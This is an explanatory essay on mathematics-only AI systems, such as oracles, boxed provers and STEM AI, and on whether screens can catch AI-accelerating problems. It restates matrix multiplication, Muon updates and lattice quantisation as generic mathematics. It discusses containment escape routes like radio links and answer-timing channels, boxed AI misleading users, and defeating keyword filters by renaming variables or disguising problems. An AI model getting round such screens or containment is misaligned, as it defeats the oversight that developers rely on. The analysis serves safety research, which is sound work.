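# AI problems posed as pure mathematics or generic code, and whether a filter can recognise them

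## What is a mathematics-only system, and why would anyone filter its problems?

A mathematics-only system is an AI that accepts only formal problems: statements to prove, objects to construct, or code to improve against a score. Its designers want it to know nothing about the wider world. Some AI safety writers see this as a way to get useful work from a very capable machine without giving it the knowledge of people, computers and institutions it would need to do harm.

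Restricting a system to mathematics limits what it knows, but people can still use its answers to build AI. A way to multiply matrices with less computation, for instance, would lower the cost of training almost any current model. Anyone who wants to keep a mathematics-only system out of AI development therefore also needs to filter the problems it accepts. A problem-level screen is a filter that uses only the submitted problem, with no information about who submitted it or what the answer is for. The objection to such screens is that much of the computation behind neural networks, the layered arithmetic on which modern AI runs, can be posed as problems about tensors (arrays of numbers), polynomials, graphs or schedules without mentioning AI.

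### Proposals to restrict the domain

The idea grew out of "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions and so affects the world only through its user. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, narrowed it to mathematics. They described computer algebra systems such as Mathematica, which differentiate, integrate and solve equations, as primitive oracles for a single domain. They considered consumer question-answering systems such as IBM's Watson poor candidates for rigorous analysis because their designs differ so much. They wanted to combine computer algebra with theorem provers so that users could trust the answers. They worried about error and deception, because a flaw that does little damage inside a mathematical tool could let a larger AI system mislead its user with answers that are hard to verify.

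Eliezer Yudkowsky's Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle is about as strict as a design can get. (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory is the standard list of axioms from which nearly all of mathematics follows.) The oracle comes at the end of an imagined conversation in which one speaker proposes tighter and tighter limits on the machine's contact with the world, and a critic points out ways around them. For example, a sealed chamber on the Moon still has a radio link, and the timing of an answer only a few bits long can still carry information. In the last version, people choose the theorems beforehand, the AI produces proofs, and a verifier outputs a single 0 or 1 before thermite destroys it. The critic concedes that this might work.

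Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described a much looser version in 2020 called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it was not modelling anything else. The main aim was to keep models of human beings out of the system, for reasons that Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant had given in *Thoughts on Human Models*. If a system has no model of what people find convincing, the fact that its design for a transit network looks good is better evidence that the design is good. *Thoughts on Human Models* also argues that a system with an accurate model of people would need little change to become one that manipulates them.

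Hubinger argued that a system whose safety depends on never thinking about humans cannot help with alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. It could still produce technology that makes advanced AI easier to build. The world would then get more powerful AI sooner, with no better idea of how to control it. This is the clearest reason in the literature on these proposals to filter a mathematics-only system's problems.

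Researchers still consider restricting an AI's domain as a way to limit risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats risk as rising with autonomy, generality and intelligence, and gives AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of a system with high intelligence but little autonomy or generality. *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 proposal from the research group Convergence Analysis, aims for systems that are strong in one domain and too weak elsewhere to cause a catastrophe. On this view, an AI for drug research does not need to learn about politics.

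### Harmless, or too weak to matter

The optimistic argument starts with developers giving the system a set of axioms, a target statement, a description of an idealised computer and its own source code. They reward it for finding a proof or disproof quickly, and return it to its initial state after every problem. Countless worlds could contain exactly those inputs, so even a perfect reasoner could not work out which one it was in, and the reset stops it from accumulating clues across problems. The goal needs no theory of human values, since a proof checker can define success exactly.

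Kumar and Garrabrant point out in *Thoughts on Human Models* that even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who set them, especially when the puzzles encode human concerns. Defenders of mathematics-only systems have suggested that, if the system must handle code, variable names and anything else that hints at the physical world should be removed. That may well help to keep the system ignorant of the world, but it also removes the clues a filter would look for, so the two safeguards work against each other.

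Pessimists mostly accept that a mathematics-only system would be safe but deny that it would be useful. According to *Boxed AI*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, safely learning that prespecified theorems have proofs seems feasible, but nobody knows how to save the world with that knowledge. One reason, given by a critic Yudkowsky imagines, is that alignment researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they want and spend most of their effort finding the right statement. If they had always had such a system, some branches of mathematics might be decades ahead, but alignment research perhaps only a month. Letting the system suggest theorems would make it more useful, but would also give it a rich channel for influencing how people design AI.

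*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* takes the opposite side. It proposes giving mathematically specified problems to a boxed AI through interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a strong prover so that false answers are very likely to fail. In principle, the method covers every problem in the class PSPACE, roughly those a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

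The argument that a mathematics-only system is too weak to rescue the world from unsafe AI seems fairly strong, but it gives much less reason to think such a system couldn't speed up AI development. Alignment researchers struggle to write down what they want, whereas an engineer who wants more efficient training can often specify a precise goal, such as fewer multiplications or a shorter running time. A system could therefore be valuable for speeding up AI even if it were nearly useless for protecting the world from it.

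### Provers and code search in 2026

Two kinds of working system now come close to this description. One is the formal prover, which *Beyond the Library* (2026) defines as a system that takes a formal statement as input and returns a formal proof. Most of the recent ones use Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. In *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), the prover receives a list of open goals and proposes one proof step. Lean runs the step and either rejects it or returns the remaining goals. For example, a proof by induction splits into a base case and an inductive case, which the prover can search separately. The search ends when no goals are left.

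Progress has been quick. Seed-Prover, which learns from its own verified proofs, had reached 50.4% on PutnamBench, a collection of formalised undergraduate-level problems. By September 2026, *Numina Fuse* (2026) notes, several provers were reporting all 672 problems solved. Provers are also used in research mathematics. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, warns that readers must run some tests on AI-generated code before they rely on it. Even a flawless check establishes only whether the proof is valid, not its end use, meaning what somebody does with the result.

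The other kind of system searches for better code. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a task consists of a description in ordinary language, a starting program, and an evaluator, which is a program that scores each candidate. A language model edits the program, the evaluator scores the result, and the system archives good versions for further editing. In one task, bin packing, items with sizes between 20 and 100 arrive one at a time, and the program must place each in a bin of capacity 150 while using few bins. In another, a rule decides which waiting job runs next in a workshop with ten machines. Neither task mentions AI, but the same format suits AI engineering. Peng and colleagues cite a related system that spent several days improving an attention kernel, a piece of code central to current language models.

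### A system that never learned about AI, and a general model behind a filter

These systems accept narrow problems, but most of them rely on models trained on much more than mathematics. AgenticEvolve runs on general language models from DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen, and many of the strongest provers began as general models before being trained further on proofs. Kripner and Straka observe that outsiders cannot audit the undisclosed text such models were trained on. They trained their own prover, NanoProof, from scratch, first on mathematical text, then on Lean code, then on processed human proofs. They did this for open research rather than safety, but NanoProof is still much closer to a system trained on nothing about AI.

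NanoProof is also weaker than Seed-Prover. It proves 50.8% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a set of olympiad and undergraduate exercises, when it has 16 attempts at each. Seed-Prover's reported score is 99.6%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of NanoProof's lack of general knowledge, because NanoProof also used very little computing power. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question which approach would do better with equal compute. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) gives another reason to doubt training from scratch. It tentatively finds that cutting parts out of a general network produces better small, narrow systems.

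Developers can instead try to remove knowledge from a general model. They can filter the text before training, or apply "unlearning", further training that suppresses a model's knowledge of a subject. Filtering has worked better so far. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites an experiment in which removing text on biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as methods applied after training did. It also warns that nobody yet understands which capabilities filtering works for, and that the best unlearning methods fail after several hundred steps of adversarial retraining. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) adds that models can reconstruct a removed capability from their remaining knowledge.

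Mathematics poses a more basic difficulty. A system whose knowledge of neural networks has been removed can still find a faster way to multiply matrices, because the problem doesn't require that knowledge. Removing the knowledge may stop the system from proposing AI research of its own, but the system can still solve an AI research problem that someone else has stated formally, and it won't be able to recognise the problem as AI research.

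The noticing then falls to a screen, and developers have roughly three ways to build one:

- A keyword list blocks problems that contain terms such as "neural network" or "gradient descent". It is cheap and easy to inspect, and renaming the variables defeats it. Provers lose nothing by the renaming: Kripner and Straka randomly rename the hypotheses in their training proofs, since the names make no difference to the mathematics.
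- A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to estimate how likely a problem is to concern AI. It can pick up patterns that no list contains, but its makers have to find examples of disguised problems to train it on.
- A model acting as judge reads the problem and reasons about what it might be for. It could know that a certain tensor describes matrix multiplication, which makes it the most capable of the three and also the slowest and most expensive to run.

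All of them depend on what the user submits. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that models trained to refuse harmful requests infer whether a request is legitimate entirely from text the user supplied. A formal statement gives them even less evidence than a conversation would.

### Where the cost of training arises

Training a neural network is mostly matrix multiplication. A typical layer takes a table of numbers X, with one row for each piece of input, and multiplies it by a table of adjustable weights W. If X has b rows and m columns, and W has m rows and n columns, the ordinary method takes b × m × n multiplications and about as many additions. Training needs two more multiplications of the same size, one to calculate how each weight should change and one to pass the error back to the previous layer. The total is about six arithmetic operations per weight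 for every row of input.

Besides doing arithmetic, chips spend time moving numbers between memory and the circuits that do the calculations. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations but involves only 3n² numbers, so a good program can use each number many times once it has fetched it. Adding the same two matrices takes one operation for every three numbers moved, so the chip spends most of its time waiting for data. The amount of data moved depends largely on the kernel, a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix product, on a graphics processor or other accelerator.

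A large training run uses thousands of accelerators, and one that is waiting for another's result costs nearly as much as one that is working. Much of that waiting depends on schedulers, the programs that decide which machine does what and when. An AI-accelerating problem is one whose solution would make training or running models cheaper or faster by reducing arithmetic, data movement or idle time.

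### The objection in premises

The case against problem-level screens runs as follows:

1. Some of the bottlenecks in AI have exact formal statements.
2. Those statements need no AI vocabulary.
3. A problem-level screen receives only the statement.
4. Therefore the screen cannot separate these problems from ordinary mathematics.

Premise 1 depends on how neural-network arithmetic can be restated as a question about tensors, polynomials or lattices, and how kernels and training schedules can be restated as generic puzzles. It applies only to AI research that can still be stated without its AI details, and a bottleneck that involves messy data or long experiments may have no formal statement at all. The best evidence for premise 2 would be a track record of systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve finding AI-relevant results from problems that never mentioned AI.

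Premise 3 is true by definition, but people can dispute whether anyone has to screen so narrowly. The evidence on that comes from what happened in 2026, when Anthropic filtered requests about building AI, and from how other fields have screened sensitive mathematics and technology.

The step to 4 is the weakest part of the argument as it stands. A screen that receives only the problem statement may still have extensive mathematical knowledge built in, and could recognise a disguised matrix product. Theorems about restated problems partly determine how far such recognition can go. But weather models and engineering simulations also multiply matrices, so a screen that blocked every such problem would turn away many harmless ones (false positives). Whether any screen could do better depends on whether usefulness for AI is a property of the problem at all.

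## How does neural-network arithmetic become a question about tensors, polynomials or lattices?

The case against problem-level screens begins with the premise that some bottlenecks in AI can be stated exactly as problems in pure mathematics. Examples include matrix multiplication, the update step in Muon (a method for training neural networks) and quantisation (storing a model's weights in fewer bits). For each, there is a published way to turn a solution to the mathematical problem into usable code with fairly little extra work.

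### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

If A and B are 2×2 matrices, each entry of their product C is a sum of two products. For example, the top-left entry is c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. Computing all four entries this way takes eight multiplications, and an engineer would like to use fewer.

The restatement turns this into a question about one fixed array of numbers. Write e_ij for the matrix with a 1 in row i and column j and zeros everywhere else. The matrix multiplication tensor is

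T = Σ e_ij ⊗ e_jk ⊗ e_ki

where the sum runs over all i, j and k. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in one array by every number in the next, so three matrices joined this way form a three-way array. The term e_ij ⊗ e_jk ⊗ e_ki contains a single 1, and it stands for an instruction: multiply a_ij by b_jk and add the result to c_ik. (The last pair of indices runs backwards by convention, as Kauers, Moosbauer and Wood (2026) explain in *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions for Matrix Multiplication*, because this gives the three matrices symmetrical roles.) For 2×2 matrices, T is a 4×4×4 block of 64 numbers, of which eight are 1 and the rest are 0.

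Now suppose someone finds another way to write the same array, as a sum of R terms:

T = u₁ ⊗ v₁ ⊗ w₁ + … + u_R ⊗ v_R ⊗ w_R

Here each u, v and w is a matrix of fixed numbers. Each term is again an instruction to sum the entries of A weighted by u, sum the entries of B weighted by v, multiply the two sums, and add the product to the entries of C with the weights in w. Since the terms add up to T, following all R instructions gives exactly C. Each instruction multiplies two unknown numbers once, so a decomposition into R terms is an algorithm with R multiplications. The smallest possible R is the tensor rank of T.

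In 1968 Volker Strassen set out to prove that the standard method was optimal. He expected a general proof to be hard, as *The geometry of rank decompositions of matrix multiplication I* (2016) recounts, so he tried the 2×2 case first and found a method with seven multiplications:

- I = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- II = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- III = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- IV = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- V = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
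- VI = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- VII = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The top-left entry of C is I + IV − V + VII. Multiplying out the brackets gives

(a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₂₂b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₂) + (a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₁₁) − (a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂) + (a₁₂b₂₁ + a₁₂b₂₂ − a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₂₂)

Ten of the twelve terms cancel in pairs, leaving a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, which is c₁₁. The other entries are c₁₂ = III + V, c₂₁ = II + IV and c₂₂ = I − II + III + VI. In tensor form, product I is the term (e₁₁ + e₂₂) ⊗ (e₁₁ + e₂₂) ⊗ (e₁₁ + e₂₂). The third factor is e₁₁ + e₂₂ because product I is added once to c₁₁ and once to c₂₂.

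Strassen's saving of one multiplication in eight matters for large matrices because his formulas never swap the order of a product, so the entries can themselves be matrices. Two n×n matrices can be cut into four blocks each and multiplied using seven half-size products instead of the usual eight. Each of those products can be split in the same way. If n = 2ᵏ, then k rounds lead to 7ᵏ = n^(log₂7) ≈ n^2.807 multiplications of single numbers, compared with n³ for the standard method. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, that is 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. Strassen's method also needs 18 block additions in each round, but the work they take grows more slowly than that of the recursive products, so they increase the total number of operations but leave the exponent the same.

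The same argument works for any small case. If an n×m matrix can be multiplied by an m×p matrix using R multiplications, large N×N matrices need about N to the power 3·log(R)/log(nmp). Strassen's scheme applied twice multiplies 4×4 matrices using 49 multiplications. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a scheme with 48, which lowers the exponent to about 2.79. Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve also searched for decompositions of this kind.

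To apply this to a neural network, a programmer only has to cut a layer's inputs X and weights W into blocks and follow the list. One round removes an eighth of the multiplications, but the time saved is smaller because the extra additions move a lot of data for little arithmetic. Kauers and colleagues' method for 6×6 blocks needs fewer operations in total than the standard algorithm once matrices have about 1,000 rows, but they don't claim that a program would already run faster at that size.

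### The exponent 9/4, and a detour through polynomials

The most famous version of the pure problem asks for the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication, written ω. Strassen showed that ω is below 2.81, and by 2026 later improvements had lowered the bound to 2.371177. OpenAI proved in October 2026 that ω is at most 9/4, and in November that it is exactly 9/4.

The October proof began with polynomials, and Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, turned it into an explicit algorithm. The method computes many products of polynomials from a smaller number of multiplications. Let A be a polynomial, and suppose we want its products with P₁, P₂, …, P_{c+1}. Form the c differences P_j − zP_{j+1} and multiply each by A. Then multiply the j-th result by z^{j−1} and add them all up:

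(AP₁ − zAP₂) + (zAP₂ − z²AP₃) + … = AP₁ − zᶜAP_{c+1}

The middle terms cancel, leaving two products. If c is large enough, these occupy separate ranges of powers of z, so we can read off AP₁ and then use the differences to find AP₂, AP₃ and so on. This gives c + 1 products for the work of c, but each difference has one more coefficient than the original polynomials, which wipes out the gain.

The improvement comes from the empty stretch between AP₁ and zᶜAP_{c+1}. Pass, generalising a step in OpenAI's proof, adds one coefficient of a further polynomial Q to each difference, so that part of the product AQ lands in the gap. An extra symbol marks these additions and keeps them from corrupting the other answers. The method now gets c + 2 results from c multiplications. Repeating it in many variables at once, and then combining the results, produces a scheme like Strassen's for very large blocks.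 Its exponent can be as close as one likes to

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

When c is large, the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c, and the formula approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) proves the same bound for every number system in which division works, and shows that these ingredients can't give a better one.

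Somebody could therefore study how many operations matrix multiplication needs while writing only about how to pack polynomial products together. This particular algorithm would do little for AI, since Pass describes it as "galactic", meaning its hidden constants are so large that it would save work only on impossibly big matrices. The lower bound doesn't constrain engineers much either. The theorem requires at least n^{9/4}/2 multiplications or divisions for n×n matrices, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). For n = 4,096 that is about 67 million, roughly a thousandth of what the standard method uses.

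This makes it difficult to screen by problem, because the famous question about ω looks the most relevant to AI but is close to useless for it, while an answer to what looks like a specialist puzzle, about the rank of one particular small tensor, might speed up real programs.

### A matrix times its own transpose

Many computations multiply a matrix A by its transpose, which is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The result AᵀA is symmetric, so computing the entries above the diagonal also gives the ones below it.

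Cut A into four blocks. The two diagonal blocks of the result are A₁₁ᵀA₁₁ + A₂₁ᵀA₂₁ and A₁₂ᵀA₁₂ + A₂₂ᵀA₂₂, which contain four smaller products of a matrix with its own transpose. One off-diagonal block is A₁₁ᵀA₁₂ + A₂₁ᵀA₂₂, which takes two general products, and the other is its mirror image. Let s be the cost of the special product as a fraction of a general one. With Strassen's method, a half-size general product costs a seventh of a full-size one, so for large matrices

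s = (4/7)s + 2/7

and s = 2/3. Arrigoni and Massini (2021), in *Efficiently Parallelizable Strassen-Based Multiplication of a Matrix by its Transpose*, built an algorithm with this saving. *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019) replaces the four special products by three when the number system contains a square root of −1, and the same equation then gives s = 1/2. The real numbers have no such root, so this doesn't help directly with ordinary neural networks. (RXTX, an algorithm that came out of a computer search, improves on 2/3 for real matrices.)

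Arrigoni and Massini describe AᵀA as an intermediate step in a wide set of problems. These include fitting a line to data by least squares and training a language model with Muon, which uses the product many times in every update.

### Muon and the problem of pushing numbers towards 1

A neural network learns by repeatedly changing its weights to reduce its errors. For each layer, the training program calculates a matrix of suggested changes, called the gradient, and averages it with those from earlier steps to get a matrix M. Older methods such as gradient descent subtract a small multiple of M from the weights, while Muon, a newer method, changes M before subtracting it.

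Any matrix can be written as M = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are mutually perpendicular and have length 1, as do the columns of V, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers called singular values. Roughly, M stretches space along certain directions, and the singular values give the amount in each. Muon replaces all the positive singular values with 1 and uses UVᵀ as the update, so directions in which the gradient is weak count as much as the dominant ones. The usual justification, given in *The Polar Express* (Amsel, Persson and colleagues, 2025), is that UVᵀ is the direction of steepest descent when the size of an update is measured by the most it can stretch any input.

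*Gram Newton-Schulz* describes Muon as becoming the method of choice for leading language models, with Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5 as examples. Training with Muon takes fewer steps than with AdamW, the older standard method, but each step needs more computation to find UVᵀ, and this extra computation grows rapidly with the size of the model.

The direct way to find UVᵀ is to compute U, Σ and V and then discard Σ. In Amsel and colleagues' tests on a small language model, this doubled the time for each training step, since the standard algorithms make poor use of graphics processors. Those processors are very good at matrix products, and there is a way to use nothing else. The matrix MMᵀM equals UΣ³Vᵀ, because the perpendicular columns of U and V cancel in the middle. In the same way, M multiplied by two further copies of MᵀM gives UΣ⁵Vᵀ. So computing aM + bMMᵀM + cMMᵀMMᵀM has the effect of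 applying the polynomial

p(x) = ax + bx³ + cx⁵

to every singular value separately, without anyone having to know what the singular values are. The program first divides M by a measure of its overall size, so that all the singular values lie between 0 and 1. Then it applies polynomials again and again until the values are near 1.

The matrix has now dropped out of the problem. What remains is a question about ordinary functions of one variable: which odd polynomials of degree 5, applied one after another, bring every number between ℓ and 1 closest to 1? Here ℓ is some small positive number below which we stop caring. (A singular value of exactly 0 stays at 0, whatever the polynomial.)

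The first solution to be widely used with Muon applies one polynomial repeatedly:

p(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

Keller Jordan, one of Muon's designers, found these coefficients by numerical search, and PyTorch, a library many researchers use to train neural networks, has them as its defaults. We can see their effect by following a small singular value, 0.01, through five steps. At first the x³ and x⁵ terms are negligible, so each step multiplies the value by about 3.44, taking it to 0.034, then 0.118, then 0.400. The fourth step takes it slightly above 1, to 1.093, and the fifth brings it down to 0.699.

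The final drop from 1.09 to 0.70 is normal for this polynomial, since p(1) is also 0.701. It moves even a singular value that is already at its target of 1 away by 30%. With more steps, our value keeps jumping between roughly 0.7 and 1.1, which agrees with Amsel and colleagues' observation that the method stalls at an error of about 0.3. Jordan accepted this in exchange for speed. Newton–Schulz, the classical method from numerical analysis, uses (15x − 10x³ + 3x⁵)/8, which leaves 1 unchanged but multiplies small values by only 1.875 at each step, so our 0.01 reaches just 0.23 after five steps.

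### How Polar Express improves the polynomials

The polynomial can change from step to step. A good first step might enlarge the small values as much as possible and allow large errors elsewhere, which later steps correct. Jiacheng You had already searched for a sequence of six different polynomials, and Amsel and colleagues worked out the best possible sequence.

Their method chooses the polynomials one at a time. The first, p₁, is the polynomial that maps the interval [ℓ, 1] closest to 1, measured by worst-case error. It turns [ℓ, 1] into a new interval, p₂ is the best polynomial for that interval, and so on. Amsel and colleagues prove that no other sequence of the same length and degree has a smaller worst-case error, although choosing the best next step often gives a bad overall result in other optimisation problems. The reason is roughly that rescaling a polynomial doesn't raise its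 degree, so the difficulty of the remaining steps depends only on the ratio between the ends of the interval. The best polynomial at each step makes that ratio as small as possible, and a smaller ratio never makes the later steps harder.

A classical theorem of Chebyshev's identifies the best polynomial at each step. For degree 5, the polynomial's error must reach its maximum size at four points of the interval, alternating between too high and too low. These conditions give a small system of equations that a computer can solve before training, so the program only looks up the stored coefficients during training.

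The table shows how each of the three methods changes a singular value of 0.01. The last column uses the coefficients that Amsel and colleagues published for ℓ = 0.001, without the 1% safety margin they add to guard against rounding errors.

| Step | Newton–Schulz | Jordan's polynomial | Polar Express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.034 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.118 | 0.339 |
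| 3 | 0.066 | 0.400 | 1.227 |
| 4 | 0.123 | 1.093 | 0.894 |
| 5 | 0.228 | 0.699 | 1.103 |

The first Polar Express polynomial multiplies small numbers by more than 8. It also sends 1 to 1.99, which is far from the target of 1, but later steps correct this. After five steps, every value that started between 0.001 and 1 is within about 0.12 of the target, and a sixth step reduces the error to about 0.001. All three methods use the same amount of computation per step.

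Amsel and colleagues then trained GPT-2 models with 774 million parameters using each version. With a billion tokens (word fragments) of training text, Polar Express reached a validation loss of 3.340, compared with 3.398 for Jordan's polynomial. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. With ten billion tokens the gap was much smaller, 2.913 against 2.921. In a separate test on a smaller model, neither using more than six steps nor computing UVᵀ exactly brought any further improvement. A better polynomial can therefore improve training, but once the approximation is good enough, more accuracy makes almost no difference.

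There is more to gain from reducing the computation in each step. A degree-5 step takes three matrix products. The program computes XXᵀ, squares the result, and multiplies a combination of the two by X. The first two products both multiply a matrix by its own transpose, because XXᵀ is symmetric and squaring it is the same as multiplying it by its transpose. A faster scheme for multiplying a matrix by its transpose would therefore apply to two of the three products in every step of Muon.

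Finding UVᵀ is also a much older problem than Muon. Amsel and colleagues list applications in electronic structure calculations and in lattice quantum chromodynamics, which simulates the forces between quarks. The one-variable problem arose separately in homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, and a group of cryptographers published a similar method for it in 2022. Homomorphic encryption systems can add and multiply but can't easily test which of two numbers is larger, so they approximate the test by composing polynomials that send positive numbers to 1 and negative numbers to −1. For an odd polynomial, this is the same as sending positive numbers to 1.

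### Storing weights as points of a lattice

The third restatement concerns memory. Developers usually store each weight of a language model in 16 bits, so a model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes. At 2 bits per weight, it would fill about 17.5 gigabytes and would often run faster, because the chip would have less data to fetch.

A 2-bit weight can take only four values, and the simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest of four evenly spaced numbers. Another method treats each group of eight weights as a point in eight-dimensional space. At 2 bits per weight, a group gets 16 bits, enough to label 65,536 points, and the program stores the label of the nearest point. Rounding the weights separately amounts to placing those points on a cubic grid, and some other arrangements leave smaller errors.

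The pure version of the problem has no weights and no limit on the number of points. A lattice is a regular, endless arrangement of points, such as the corners of identical cubes stacked to fill space. The problem is to find which lattice with one point per unit of volume has the smallest mean squared distance, per coordinate, between a random location and the nearest lattice point.

In the cubic lattice, each coordinate misses its nearest whole number by an amount spread evenly between −½ and ½, so the mean squared error per coordinate is 1/12, or 0.0833, in every dimension. In the plane, a hexagonal lattice lowers this to 0.0802. In eight dimensions, the E8 lattice lowers it to 0.0717, a figure John Conway and Neil Sloane calculated in the 1980s, which is 14% below the cubic value. No arrangement in any number of dimensions can get below 0.0585, so E8 achieves nearly half of the greatest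 possible improvement.

Points in the E8 lattice have either eight whole-number coordinates or eight coordinates halfway between whole numbers, and in both cases the coordinates add up to an even number. Compared with the cubic lattice, E8 removes half of the whole-number points and puts the same number of new points into the holes. This reduces the greatest possible distance from a location to its nearest lattice point from 1.41 to 1. For example, (½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½) is 1.41 from the nearest points of the cubic lattice, but it is a point of E8 because its coordinates add up to 4.

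Finding the nearest point is also quick. The algorithm rounds every coordinate to the nearest whole number. If the total is odd, it takes the coordinate that rounding moved the most and rounds it the other way. For example, (0.7, 0.1, 0, 0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0) first becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), whose total is odd. Rounding moved the 0.4 the most, so it becomes 1 instead of 0, giving (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The algorithm then repeats these steps with halfway values such as 0.5 and −0.5, and keeps whichever of the two candidates is nearer to the original point, which here is the first.

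*E8-QAT* (2026) uses this procedure to train models at 2 bits per weight. The weights keep changing during training, so the program has to find their nearest lattice points repeatedly, and searching through 65,536 possibilities each time would take a lot of computation. The method uses the whole lattice during training and 65,536 points near the centre for compact storage. *SQuAT* (2026) sorts the points of E8 into shells by their distance from the centre. The first three shells contain 240, 2,160 and 6,720 points. One version projects the points onto a sphere, so that the code records the direction of a group of weights separately from its size.

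The best evidence that the choice of lattice matters comes from an earlier method. *QuIP#* (2024) compared several sets of points on the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The model scored 3.12 at full precision. At 2 bits per weight, it scored 4.16 with points based on E8 and 4.41 with points based on D4, a four-dimensional lattice whose error in the pure problem is higher, at 0.0766. The results match the theoretical order, but they cover only two lattices. A set of points that a clustering algorithm fitted to a bell curve did worst, at 4.45, even though the weights roughly followed a bell curve after the method mixed them together. We shouldn't expect the 14% figure to carry over exactly, because real codes have a limited number of points and real weights are not spread evenly through space.

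Unlike the Muon polynomials, this use of a lattice did not require anyone to solve a new problem. Conway and Sloane published the lattice's properties and the fast rounding method decades before large language models existed. A system that accepted only mathematical questions could have produced the same results without being asked about AI.

### What is left of AI in the final statements

Someone who wanted answers to these problems could submit them in roughly this form:

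1. Let T = Σ e_ij ⊗ e_jk ⊗ e_ki, with i, j and k running from 1 to 4. Write T as a sum of as few terms u ⊗ v ⊗ w as possible.
2. Find five odd polynomials of degree at most 5 whose composition has the smallest maximum distance from 1 on the interval [0.001, 1].
3. Find a lattice in eight-dimensional space, with one point per unit of volume, that minimises the mean squared distance from a random location to the nearest lattice point.

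None of them mentions a network, a weight or a training step. A mathematician who works on tensors would immediately recognise the first as matrix multiplication in this form, but a change of basis can make the same tensor look quite different.

The only clues in the second statement are its numbers. Numerical analysts normally want about sixteen correct digits, so a request for the best result after just five steps, each needing little computation, suggests that the person asking cares more about speed than accuracy. Amsel and colleagues chose 0.001 as the lower limit because they train in a low-precision number format. But the cryptographers also had to limit the number of multiplications, and they could have posed the same problem with a different lower limit. Jordan's coefficients would be a stronger clue, since anyone can find them in PyTorch's documentation, but the problem doesn't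 require them.

The third problem contains no numbers that would identify it as an AI problem. Even if it asked for exactly 65,536 points, that would suggest only that someone wants to store each label in two bytes, which could equally be true of a music recording.

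## How do accelerator kernels and training schedules become generic puzzles?

The cost of training depends on the amount of arithmetic and on how long chips wait for data and for each other. Kernels and schedules determine the waiting time. Writing them is practical programming, but several of the problems involved can be stated exactly without mentioning chips or neural networks, and some of these statements are decades old.

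### Moving data as a game with pebbles

An accelerator has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one close to the circuits that do the arithmetic. On Nvidia's A100, the slow memory holds about 80 gigabytes and delivers 1.5 terabytes a second, according to *FlashSinkhorn* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026). The fast memory holds only about 20 megabytes but delivers 19 terabytes a second. The circuits work on numbers in fast memory, so whoever writes a kernel has to plan what to fetch, when to fetch it, and what to discard to make room.

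Hong and Kung (1981), in *I/O Complexity*, turned this planning into the red–blue pebble game. The board is a graph. Each point stands for a number, either an input or the result of an operation, and arrows run from the numbers an operation uses to its result. A red pebble on a point means that the number is in fast memory, and a blue pebble means that it is in slow memory. The player has S red pebbles and as many blue ones as necessary. At the start every input has a blue pebble, and the game ends when every output has one. There are four moves:

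- Load: put a red pebble on a point that has a blue one.
- Save: put a blue pebble on a point that has a red one.
- Compute: put a red pebble on a point if every point with an arrow into it has a red pebble.
- Delete: remove any pebble.

The aim is to finish with as few loads and saves as possible; other moves don't count. To compute (x + y) × z with three red pebbles, the player loads x and y, computes the sum with the third pebble, removes the pebbles from x and y, loads z, computes the product and saves it. This takes four loads and saves in total, the minimum, because all three inputs must be loaded and the output must be saved. The game can't be finished with two red pebbles, because the addition alone needs three.

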